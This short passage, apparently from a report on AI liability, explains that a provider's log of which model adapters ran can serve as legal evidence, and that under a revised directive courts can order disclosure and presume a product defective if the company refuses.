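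As the last row of the table shows, the provider's record of which adapters ran also has a legal use. Without it, there may be no way to establish whether the blend caused the answer. Under the revised directive, courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that its product was defective if the company refuses.
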